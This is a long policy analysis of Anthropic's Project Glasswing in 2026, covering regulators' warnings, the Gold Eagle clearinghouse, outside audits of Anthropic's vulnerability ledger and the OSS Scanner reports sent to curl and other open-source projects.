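Many of the official warnings came before Anthropic's report, so they responded to the April launch, not to the partners' 10,000 flaws. By 12 April, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva had warned that the international monetary system was unprepared for AI-driven cyber risks, according to the OECD's *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System* (2026), a machine-written news summary. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 15 April in which an unnamed source said the European Central Bank would question bankers about the model. They also mention unnamed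 senior bank executives who called such models a serious threat.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the issue "a very serious challenge for all of us" that month, according to PYMNTS's *Financial Officials Sound Alarm About Anthropic’s Banking Risk*. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 countries. On 18 May, Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic would brief the board at his request. The board said it welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other firms, but that statement does not confirm that the briefing took place.

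British authorities gave firms the most specific instructions. On 15 May the Bank of England, the finance ministry and the FCA, Britain's main financial regulator, told firms to take "active steps". They said boards should understand the risk, and firms should be able to fix more flaws faster, keep track of the outside software they use, and recover quickly from disruption. The three authorities said they did not intend the statement to add new expectations. A few days later, American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* noted that no US financial regulator had made a comparable public statement.

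The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors committed on 19 May to share more information and map the cyber risks of AI models.

The studies published after Anthropic's report were longer but made little use of its figures. In an IMF note of 30 June, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argued that AI speeds up the discovery and possible exploitation of flaws, and that shared infrastructure can turn this into a risk for the whole system. The July studies by the ESRB and by Aldasoro and colleagues don't mention the report's figure of 10,000. Aldasoro and colleagues instead counted critical CVEs, which rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Their data ended on 18 May, four days before the report.

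They also estimated that each attempt at a complete attack on a company network would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. Mythos Preview completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network in six of ten attempts, so each success there would cost roughly $8,000 to $17,000. A cost per success can't be calculated for a cheap model that never completes the attack.

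The ESRB described three ways attacks might unfold but did not say how likely any of them was. In the mildest, criminals steal from small banks and cryptocurrency firms, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. In another, foreign intelligence services spy on big EU banks and financial authorities for a long time without stopping any payments. In the worst, a state launches a coordinated attack on payment and settlement systems, accompanied by a disinformation campaign. The ESRB expected attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term but thought defenders would probably benefit more in the long run.

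### Letting partners share what they found

If one flaw can affect forty banks, the first bank to learn of it needs to be able to warn the others, but the Glasswing agreements initially limited this. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that Glasswing never had a specific non-disclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and Anthropic had written it into their contracts. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them.

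In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings, tools and advice outside the programme, as long as they followed the norms of responsible disclosure. Partners could share them with other companies, regulators, government agencies, maintainers, the media or the public.

On 18 May, US congressman Josh Gottheimer released a letter asking Anthropic for this change. American Banker reported that Anthropic had told its partners about the change by then, so the letter can't have prompted the decision, though political pressure may have contributed.

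JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, but others had joined by 22 May, when Anthropic described the fraudulent transfer that one of its "partner banks" had stopped. Under the new terms, JPMorganChase could warn a small local bank about a flaw in a database they both used, but it had no duty to. The small bank probably couldn't repair the database itself, though it could switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. Partners still had a reason to keep some findings to themselves, because each additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely.

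### Firms and countries without access

Warnings also don't give banks the means to search their own code. The Spanish central bank's spring review, *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (Banco de España, 2026), described Glasswing as open by invitation to a small group of US firms. The IMF worried about poorer countries, where attackers may find weaker defences. The ESRB added that small institutions everywhere are at a disadvantage because some costs, such as security tools and specialist staff, don't shrink with the size of the bank.

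Firms without access still benefit when a partner fixes software they use. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a Spanish bank gets the same update as an American one. The disadvantage is greatest for software a bank wrote itself, because no partner is likely to search that code. A bank that could use GPT-5.5 also had a tool similar to Mythos Preview by one measure. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

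On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. According to the ESRB, institutions in some but not all EU countries eventually gained access.

Anthropic then withdrew its latest models, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The ESRB reports that US export controls had restricted the models to US nationals, and that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to comply. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued in a 2 July post, listed on the company's *Insights*, that the cut-off had not slowed Chinese developers, and that the US was still slowing defenders even though Fable 5 was back.

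The government had lifted the ban by mid-July, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The ban still supported the ESRB's point that European banks can't count on early access to such models, since another government can end that access.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the findings, and help decide which patches should come first, working with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to take part.

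The order also directed CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, to make security tools easier to get for organisations such as community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities. Where appropriate, these tools could include the most capable AI models.

Under a separate part of the order, the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which new models were capable enough at cyber tasks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order calls the arrangement voluntary and rules out using it to create mandatory licensing.

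### What Gold Eagle does

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline, and said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

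Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can submit one, even anonymously, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Software analyses and ranks the reports for the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has handled coordinated disclosure for decades. A White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would then prioritise and fix the confirmed flaws.

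In the payments example, ten banks might find the flaw in the same week and each report it to the library's maintainers. If they reported it to Gold Eagle instead, the maintainers could receive one confirmed report, and the government could warn the other thirty banks when the update was ready.

Aldasoro and colleagues give an economic argument for this kind of coordination. A bank that searches a shared software library for vulnerabilities pays the whole cost, but it also makes every other user of the library safer. Banks acting alone may therefore search too little.

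The White House did not name the participating companies, but Anthropic said it would join. The system depends on legal protection for companies that share security information. At launch, Congress had authorised that protection only until 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

### Moussouris's criticism

Moussouris accepted that nobody was setting priorities across industries, but doubted that a clearinghouse would solve this. In *Gold Eagle*, which Luta Security published three days after the launch, she compared a disclosure programme without the internal means to process reports to "an organism without a digestive system".

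Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate searches only among its participants. They might waste less computing time, but she expected other researchers to keep scanning whatever they liked and reporting directly to maintainers, who would still get duplicate reports.

She also objected to setting priorities centrally, because the right order for patches depends on who is installing them. A hospital may run a program on the public internet while a bank runs the same program on an isolated network, so the hospital should patch first. This is a good argument against a single national ranking, but it matters less for Gold Eagle's other tasks, because whether two reports describe the same flaw doesn't depend on who runs the software.

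A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract attackers, because they could break into one database instead of a thousand companies. Gold Eagle overlapped with three private efforts: Akrites, Athena, and Lightwell, a service through which IBM and Red Hat sell fixes.

A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quoted Moussouris as saying that the CERT Coordination Center couldn't afford enough analysts, and that the Treasury lacked the trust the centre and CISA had built with researchers and maintainers. She still saw "real value" in a clearinghouse that checked reports and removed duplicates well. She wanted the government to record how quickly flaws were being fixed now, so it could later tell whether Gold Eagle had helped.

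Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, went further and saw no need for the clearinghouse. He said Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and that the government should rebuild the agency after its staff cuts. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard leads Athena, thought AI users had become so good at recognising false findings that confirming findings was no longer a major need. He may be right about deciding whether a flaw is real, but in May the model's severity ratings were much less reliable.

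Lorenc did think the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Gold Eagle could probably help banks most in this way, because a small bank may not know that it uses a faulty library.

### Changes to patching rules

CISA changed its patching rules in June with a directive that set a three-day deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws. One reason the agency gave was AI's effect on the number of flaws and the speed of attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

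The directive binds federal agencies, and CISA only encourages others, including banks, to follow it. It also affects some private companies, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory from 7 December 2026. Banks that use the same cloud services may benefit if the providers fix flaws faster for all their customers.

The British statement, by contrast, reinforced existing rules, and the ESRB set no new deadline for European banks. The ESRB wrote that the rules on testing and managing changes keep systems stable but can also delay urgent fixes. The bank in the payments example could not have met CISA's three-day limit if a regulator had imposed it, because the supplier's update didn't arrive until day 9.

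### Tracing a financial loss

Neither the ESRB nor Aldasoro and colleagues trace any financial loss to a flaw that an AI model found. The ESRB's scenarios are hypothetical, and Aldasoro and colleagues' breach figures end in 2025 and contain more detail on the type of attack than on the tools used.

To connect a loss to Glasswing, investigators would have to identify the flaw the attacker used and show that the model had found it and that the attacker had learned of it from the resulting patch or a leak. If the attacker had found the flaw independently, the loss would instead be an argument for finding and fixing such flaws sooner.

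## June to November 2026: outsiders check Anthropic's public record

On 8 June, Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Most of the company's findings in open-source software were still secret at the time. The next day Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, published the first of four reviews of Anthropic's ledger and dashboard.

Garrity had kept his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic since April because the launch offered so little evidence. His November review for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), explains that he searches CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's ledger, and reads advisories by hand to catch what a search would miss. He publishes the list, so others can check it.

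VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and exploits, which gives it a reason to write sharp headlines on the subject. But most of the numbers in Garrity's reviews come from Anthropic's own pages. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the November review with Anthropic's dashboard for the German site KIberblick. He found the individual figures correct but disagreed with VulnCheck about what some of them meant. (He has an interest too, since he runs a small AI vulnerability search of his own.)

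### Three months without an update

In June the ledger listed 27 fixed findings, while the dashboard listed 88 advisories. Garrity also noticed that the ledger left out the FreeBSD flaw, the only one Anthropic had identified by CVE number at the launch. By his count, all the fixed findings had CVE numbers, but the ledger included the numbers for only 14.

Anthropic's 45-day wait after a patch was an innocent explanation for the gap between 27 and 88. If a maintainer released a patch on 20 May, Anthropic could properly leave it out of the ledger until early July.

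That explanation stopped applying over the summer. Maintainers had patched 97 findings by 22 May, so Anthropic should normally have published the details of all 97 by 6 July. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported on 28 July that the ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries and that Anthropic had disclosed nothing new.

In August Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he thought Anthropic had abandoned the ledger "from day one". The host, Josh Bressers, suspected that the company had found out how much human work disclosure takes and hoped nobody would notice if it stopped. But Anthropic had not abandoned the ledger. It lists updates on 26 August, 2 October and 2 November, and the FreeBSD flaw is now on the dashboard. For the first three months, though, outsiders could not use the ledger to follow what happened to the findings.

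The ledger can also mislead later readers. It gives each published finding a reveal date, but Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that this date didn't match the day the finding appeared. Someone relying on those dates could conclude that Anthropic had been publishing findings steadily all summer.

Other parts of the record were also inconsistent. In September the main ledger contained 82 CVE numbers, but Anthropic's separate list had 70. For GitHub advisories the figures were 77 and 49. Garrity wondered whether AI had helped compile the ledger without enough human checking, though the mismatches alone can't establish their cause.

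### Why Anthropic counted 629 patches and VulnCheck 217

The table combines Garrity's counts from the ledger with the totals on Anthropic's dashboard.

| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
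| Withdrawn entries | not given | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate entries | not given | 2 | 1,654 |
| True positive rate | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

VulnCheck's main complaint in November was that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The 15 is the increase in ledger entries marked "fixed". Over the same eight weeks, the dashboard's patch count rose by 208.

The other patched findings are probably on the ledger under a different status. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's full breakdown for November, which includes 4,866 entries with the status "disclosed", meaning that Anthropic has told the maintainers. Adding the fixed entries gives:

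217 + 4,866 = 5,083

The dashboard lists 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, only four more, so nearly all of them are marked "fixed" or "disclosed" on the ledger. Since Anthropic counts patches only among reported findings, about 412 patched ones (629 − 217) must still be marked "disclosed".

The 45-day wait can explain only about half of those. The dashboard already counted 421 patches on 8 September, so those patches were at least 55 days old by 2 November. Even if all 208 newer patches were still waiting, about 204 older ones should have appeared as fixed. Anthropic may withhold details longer when a patch is hard to deploy, and it may have reclassified some findings. But after the long silence over the summer, a slow update is at least as likely.

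So 629 is the better count of patches, and 217 is closer to the number whose details Anthropic has published. Garrity was right that outsiders could check far fewer fixes than Anthropic reported, but wrong to conclude that fixing had almost stopped.

Garrity compared VulnCheck's separate count of 442 CVEs with the 217 fixes and wrote that he had tracked more than twice as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic had disclosed. The 442 are more comparable to the 230 CVE records that Anthropic counted across its ledger, about 95 of which were listed publicly on its dashboard. Garrity's list also covers work outside the ledger, including the 28 Firefox flaws that VulnCheck counted in April, none of which is on Anthropic's list.

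The 442 CVEs are about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 up to that point. This percentage doesn't measure Glasswing's share, because outsiders can measure only the open-source work, as Cornelißen points out. The ledger doesn't include fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products. A count based on credits also misses Mozilla's 271 fixes.

### How many reports led to a patch

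VulnCheck compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. As with the May figures, the number of reports is a fairer base:

22 May: 97 ÷ 1,596 ≈ 6%

2 November: 629 ÷ 5,087 ≈ 12%

The share doubled even though Anthropic had since sent more than twice as many reports as it had before. Some of the new reports had only just arrived, so maintainers will eventually patch more than 12%.

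The 1,596 reports from before 22 May are a better test, because all of them were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, 967 of them, or 61%, would still have no known patch. The real share is probably higher, since some of the patches must have been for later reports. It could be lower if many of the early reports were duplicates, or if Anthropic missed many patches.

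Maintainers had also become less likely to respond. By May they had acknowledged 1,451 of 1,596 reports (91%), and by November 3,635 of 5,087 (71%). Most of the increase in reports came from direct reports, which no outside firm had checked and which rose from 1,129 to 3,225.

Cornelißen reports a much higher rate for his own findings, saying that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120. He credits the checking each finding gets before he sends it. The number of findings per project probably doesn't explain the difference, because his 15 projects received an average of eight each and Anthropic's 680 projects received about seven and a half. However, a few projects could still have very long queues despite these averages, and he didn't say how old his reports were or how serious the flaws were.

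Anthropic's own queue grew too. In June, Garrity estimated that the company would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace so far. By November it had reported about 3,500 more findings to maintainers, but its models had produced nearly 15,000 new candidates, so the number still unreported rose from about 21,400 to 32,900. Triage would rule out many of those.

The queue of confirmed findings is more worrying. By November the outside firms had judged 6,009 findings real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 after such a review. The difference is 4,147, compared with 1,259 in May. That gap includes duplicates and flaws others had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet passed on many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

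Outsiders also can't see most of that queue. The ledger had 193 entries waiting for disclosure. Even if every duplicate and withdrawn entry also came from the confirmed queue, roughly 1,900 confirmed findings would have no entry, unless Anthropic had sent some of them to maintainers directly.

### Duplicates, withdrawals and the true positive rate

Between September and November, the number of duplicates on the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. (VulnCheck gives 1,654 in its text and 1,670 in its table. Only the lower number makes the categories add up to 7,349.) Garrity wrote that this was "exactly what I warned about in September": the longer Anthropic kept findings to itself, the more likely somebody else was to find and fix them first.

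But on the ledger, "duplicate" means that Anthropic later recognised a finding as the same bug as another of its own findings. If a flaw turns out to be already known, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn. The label is easy to misread because the page for an individual finding can also carry the verdict "duplicate", where it means that the issue was already known or that someone had reported it separately.

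The duplicates are still a problem because Anthropic says it had already reported many of them. Some maintainers had probably received two reports of the same bug and had to work out for themselves that they matched. VulnCheck put duplicates at 4.4% of all candidates, but Anthropic had not compared most candidates with ledger entries. Duplicates were 23% of ledger entries.

Anthropic has withdrawn 419 entries. It withdraws an entry when it retracts the finding, when the issue was already known, or when it edits the details, since an edited document gets a new hash and a new entry. Anthropic hasn't said how many it withdrew for each reason, so the total doesn't show how many findings were mistakes or how many flaws others found first.

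Other evidence better supports Garrity's warning about rediscovery. In September he identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic wrote on 16 November that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure windows*.

VulnCheck also thought it odd that the true positive rate had risen while duplicates and withdrawals increased. Both can happen at once because the 94.2% rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the candidates, and a duplicate of a real bug still counts as real. Garrity suspected that maintainers' later decisions don't affect the rate, and by Anthropic's definition he is right.

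The overall share of findings confirmed rose from 90.8% to 94.2%, so the firms must have confirmed nearly 96% of those they reviewed after May (4,283 of 4,476). The models may have improved, since the count includes findings from newer ones as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic may also have become better at choosing which candidates to send for review. It hasn't published enough to distinguish between these explanations.

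Poireault made the opposite mistake by treating the ledger as stronger evidence than it is. He subtracted the duplicate and withdrawn entries from 7,349 and described the remaining 5,276 as validated, unique vulnerabilities. That figure includes the 3,225 direct reports, which Anthropic warns may contain false positives, so outside firms can have confirmed at most about 2,050. VulnCheck's description of all 7,349 as "made public" is also generous, because most entries show only a hash, a status and severity ratings. Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared.

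### Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers'

Garrity's strongest finding concerns severity. In September he looked at the findings that had a rating from both Claude and the maintainer. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers must therefore have lowered at least 44% of the findings that Claude considered serious:

(91.5 − 51.3) ÷ 91.5 ≈ 0.44

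The outside firms had mostly agreed with Claude's severity ratings. Of the 1,868 findings compared on the November dashboard, Claude rated 76.6% high or critical and the firms 75.5%. The firms lowered 169 ratings and raised 56, but most of those changes were from critical to high, which doesn't affect the share rated high or critical.

Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see when it assigns a rating. It says the outside firms take this context into account and so tend to give lower ratings. In these figures, the firms' corrections were small, and much of the disagreement seems to appear only when the maintainer reads the report.

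The two comparisons cover different findings, so the size of the gap between firms and maintainers is uncertain. Garrity didn't give the size of the maintainers' sample, but it is probably small, because the ledger showed only 202 fixed findings at the time. The sample may even make Claude look more accurate than it is, because maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, and maintainers may not publish one for a bug they think is trivial.

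Anthropic generally defers to maintainers on severity, though they can be wrong and some might prefer a milder label for their own software. The May estimate of nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws was based on reviewers' ratings, and would probably be considerably lower using maintainers' ratings.

Since June, Garrity has asked for the CVSS values, which would show whether Claude and the maintainers disagree about what an attacker needs, such as a login, or about how much damage an attack would do. Without those values, it's hard to know how to correct the model.

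### Two flaws under attack

By 9 November VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. Garrity took this as a sign that the warnings of danger at Glasswing's launch didn't match the evidence.

VulnCheck defines exploitation broadly, so two is a low number. Its list includes everything in CISA's catalogue and adds vulnerabilities based on evidence from company advisories, researchers' posts, decoy systems and its own network of deliberately vulnerable machines. Garrity told Open Source Security that the entries aren't equal, since one might record a single attack by a government and another a botnet that has hijacked thousands of computers.

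One of the two flaws, CVE-2026-26980, is in Ghost, a system for publishing websites. It lets attackers read anything in the site's database without logging in, and VulnCheck saw attackers try it on VulnCheck's own machines. Ghost is a typical target, since a third of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of the year were in systems for managing website content. The other flaw, CVE-2026-61500, was not among the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November.

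At the 1.3% rate that VulnCheck found for AI-discovered flaws in general, attackers would have used about six of these 442 flaws instead of two. Timing could easily explain the difference, since many of the CVEs were only a few months old.

Anthropic would also hope for a low number. If maintainers patch a flaw and users install the patch before any attacker learns of it, nobody exploits it. Garrity himself wrote in July that AI discovery gives defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers find them. The count of two could also mean that attackers had little use for most of the flaws, because they were hard to reach or were in software that isn't exposed to the internet.

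The disclosures hadn't set off a wave of known attacks by November, but that doesn't show what attackers would have done if they had found the same flaws first.

### Overdue findings

Ten unpublished findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit by 9 June, and more than 150 by 28 July. In August Garrity thought the number might be two or three hundred.

Anthropic addressed the backlog on 16 November, when it announced shorter deadlines for 2027. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it gave maintainers 30 more days to fix overdue high- and critical-severity flaws before it would publish them on the dashboard. That puts the deadline in mid-December. IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, says reports of flaws still unpatched will appear on the dashboard from 1 January 2027. As of early December, neither date had arrived.

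If any of the ten findings from June is serious and still unpatched, its maintainers will have had more than nine months to fix it instead of three. Anthropic's policy states only aims, so this may not count as a breach, but the delay is far longer than the ordinary 14-day extension. The policy also says Anthropic will communicate adjustments "as appropriate". Anthropic may have told individual maintainers about any adjustments months earlier, but people following the ledger couldn't see that.

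Missing the deadlines hid the flaws from attackers who read the ledger, but also from users who could have taken precautions. The delay is harder to defend because Anthropic, in arguing for the new deadlines, wrote that it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. The overdue findings had been waiting longer than that.

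## October and November 2026: reports sent without human review

By October, Anthropic's models were producing candidates much faster than people could review them. On 8 October the company reported more than 29,000 candidates, of which reviewers had checked about 6,000. According to Poireault, Anthropic called itself "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It had already sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Less than four weeks later, the total had reached almost 38,000, and reviewers had checked only 6,376.

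The figure of nearly 5,000 doesn't match the dashboard of Anthropic, which counted only 3,225 direct reports on 2 November. Duplicates may explain the gap. The dashboard's total of reported findings seems to leave out the 1,654 that Anthropic later recognised as copies of its own findings. If nearly all of those had gone out unreviewed, the original number would have been:

3,225 + 1,654 = 4,879

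This is an inference from the totals. If it is right, about a third of the unreviewed reports repeated another of Anthropic's findings.

### How OSS Scanner works

On 8 October, Anthropic also opened OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to open-source projects that choose to join. The idea came from OSS-Fuzz, which Google has run since 2016 to test open-source programs with fuzzers. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes Anthropic's warning that the reports are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage" and may be invalid. Anthropic scans the projects with its strongest models, including Claude Mythos.

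A project's core maintainers apply through OSS Scanner's public GitHub repository. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) explains that they submit a file describing the project and a test environment with no internet access. Anthropic considers each application individually and looks for established projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security. The repository had 116 applications by the announcement.

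According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with confirmed high- and critical-severity reports and have time for more. That would rule out the overloaded maintainers who asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test, which inputs might come from an attacker, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they want. For example, if they tell it to trust a program's settings file, it should not report a crash that can happen only when that file is malformed.

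After the first scan, the project receives a bundle of reports by email. Each report contains an explanation of the suspected flaw, steps to reproduce it and, where possible, a proposed fix. Later scans look for flaws in new code and for older ones that the first scan missed. How often they run depends partly on demand and on how widely people use the software. A project can pause the reports at any time, or leave the service and go back to receiving only reports sent under Anthropic's standard disclosure process.

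Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline because they may be wrong. This protects volunteers from a deadline on a report nobody has checked. If Anthropic later confirms a finding through its standard process, the 90 days may start when it tells the maintainers. But if the flaw is real and neither the maintainers nor Anthropic's reviewers examine the report, the flaw can stay secret and unpatched indefinitely.

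### The test on 97 findings

Penetration testers assessed 97 findings, rated high or critical, that an early version of the scanner had produced in 48 projects. Anthropic reported that 85 met its criteria for coordinated disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

Counting duplicates as real, as Anthropic's dashboard does, 96 of the 97 findings (99%) were real. In May, the firms judged 90.6% of the serious findings real. But with only 97 findings, even a random sample would leave a 95% confidence interval for the invalid share that extends to about 5.6%. Neither Help Net Security nor Infobae explains how Anthropic chose the projects or the findings.

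The test included no findings of medium or low severity, which made up nearly three quarters of the model's candidates in May. The published results also don't show how many of the 97 kept their high or critical rating, though assessing severity had been the model's weak point in May. Anthropic acknowledged that the scanner can exaggerate severity or misunderstand what a project considers secure.

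The testers also would not have to fix the flaws themselves. They assessed about two findings per project, but a maintainer who joins may receive dozens in one email.

### Favourable accounts from OpenSSL and Apache

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's reports, including raw model output that no one had reviewed, were as good as reports from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because they let an engineer verify the problem immediately. Mozilla had found test cases that crashed Firefox useful for the same reason.

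Arapov was describing the quality of the reports. Vulnerabilities still take time to fix even when the reports are good, and OpenSSL's security inbox was already much busier than before.

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, also had a good first experience. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans that people from Alpha-Omega ran on two Apache projects with a Mythos model. The results were so specific and detailed that the foundation no longer questioned whether to use such scans, only how to use them well. A donation from Anthropic helped pay for the foundation's later work. The foundation also has a central security team that could analyse the results, which an independent project may not have.

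### curl moves lesser reports into the open

The curl project changed how it accepts reports shortly before it joined OSS Scanner. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should submit flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. Only high and critical ones would stay private. Over the previous few years, more than 90% of submissions had been below high severity.

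Stenberg called the change part of a "survival strategy" for a team that was close to its limit. He hoped that more people would share the work on each report, though he didn't expect the total work per report to fall. Outsiders could help judge a report, write the advisory and check the fix. Researchers with AI tools had been searching curl's published security fixes for mistakes and similar flaws nearby, and he wanted them to do this before a release instead of after.

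Attackers can read the same issues. Stenberg admitted that this would give them slightly longer to exploit a flaw, which would be worse for curl's users, so he kept the more serious reports private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that curl doesn't publish the full CVE record until it releases the fix, which may be several weeks after the discussion begins. Until then, an attacker who watches curl's repository can know about a flaw before a company that relies on CVE alerts.

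curl had considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But the CVE programme has an appeals process, so if curl refused to give a real vulnerability a number, someone else could assign one. The team instead raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg wanted to reject more reports in which an AI model had combined curl's options in ways that no real application would. Each report now starts with a public label showing that it needs assessment. The team then labels it low, medium or not a vulnerability, and anyone can argue for a different verdict.

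### What curl found in 45 reports

Accounts differ on how curl received its reports from Anthropic. Poireault wrote that 45 came through Glasswing and that Stenberg then used OSS Scanner and other tools to analyse 34 of them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a single automated email from OSS Scanner on 5 November, about a week after another curl maintainer, Max Dymond, had applied to join. The email listed 45 security vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated one medium and 44 low, and 23 ordinary bugs.

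Stenberg turned the 45 reports into separate public issues over several days so that his team wouldn't get them all at once, which is why VulnCheck could find only 34 on 9 November. The final verdicts came nine days later.

| | VulnCheck's count, 9 November | Stenberg's count, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published by curl | 34 | 45 |
| Low-severity vulnerabilities | 6 | 5 |
| Not vulnerabilities | 19 | 40 |
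| Awaiting assessment | 9 | 0 |

Of the 40 reports that did not describe vulnerabilities, 36 described real bugs, three described behavior that was not a bug, and one was completely wrong. The last one recommended replacing correct code in curl with a worse version, which would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

VulnCheck thought curl's early results cast doubt on Anthropic's true-positive rate. The final results are less damaging, because 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described real bugs. The curl project considered five of them vulnerabilities (11% of the reports). Anthropic's rate also includes real bugs outside a project's threat model, so an outside firm might have confirmed many of the other 36. Because the rate counts those bugs, it is a poor guide for maintainers to how many vulnerabilities a bundle contains.

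Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The share confirmed as vulnerabilities was below curl's average for the year. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the bundle, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in 2026. Part of the difference comes from curl's stricter standard, which excludes some flaws that would once have counted as low severity.

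This result doesn't contradict the test on 97 findings, because the penetration testers saw only findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, and it gave none of curl's 45 either rating. curl has also been searched unusually thoroughly. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes a post from 24 August in which Stenberg wrote that Mythos "says it can't find any more". The AI system of Fort's company, AISLE, then found flaws that led to six CVEs, so the empty result in August didn't mean that curl had no flaws left. OSS Scanner produced its 45 reports ten weeks after Stenberg's post. It may have used a newer model, searched newer code or reported more trivial problems.

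The curl project's disclosure policy says not to email vulnerability reports, because the team loses track of them, and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. OSS Scanner did both, and Stenberg had to write scripts and do a lot of manual work to file the reports. He found them excessively long even for simple problems.

A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the report and write the fix. By 18 November, curl had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems and hadn't yet analysed the 23 ordinary bugs from the same email.

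### Does consent settle the complaint?

VulnCheck objected that OSS Scanner shifts the work of checking findings from Anthropic to maintainers. But maintainers opt in to this work and can withdraw their projects later. Stenberg wrote that curl had joined willingly, and that someone else would probably have found and reported the same problems if it hadn't.

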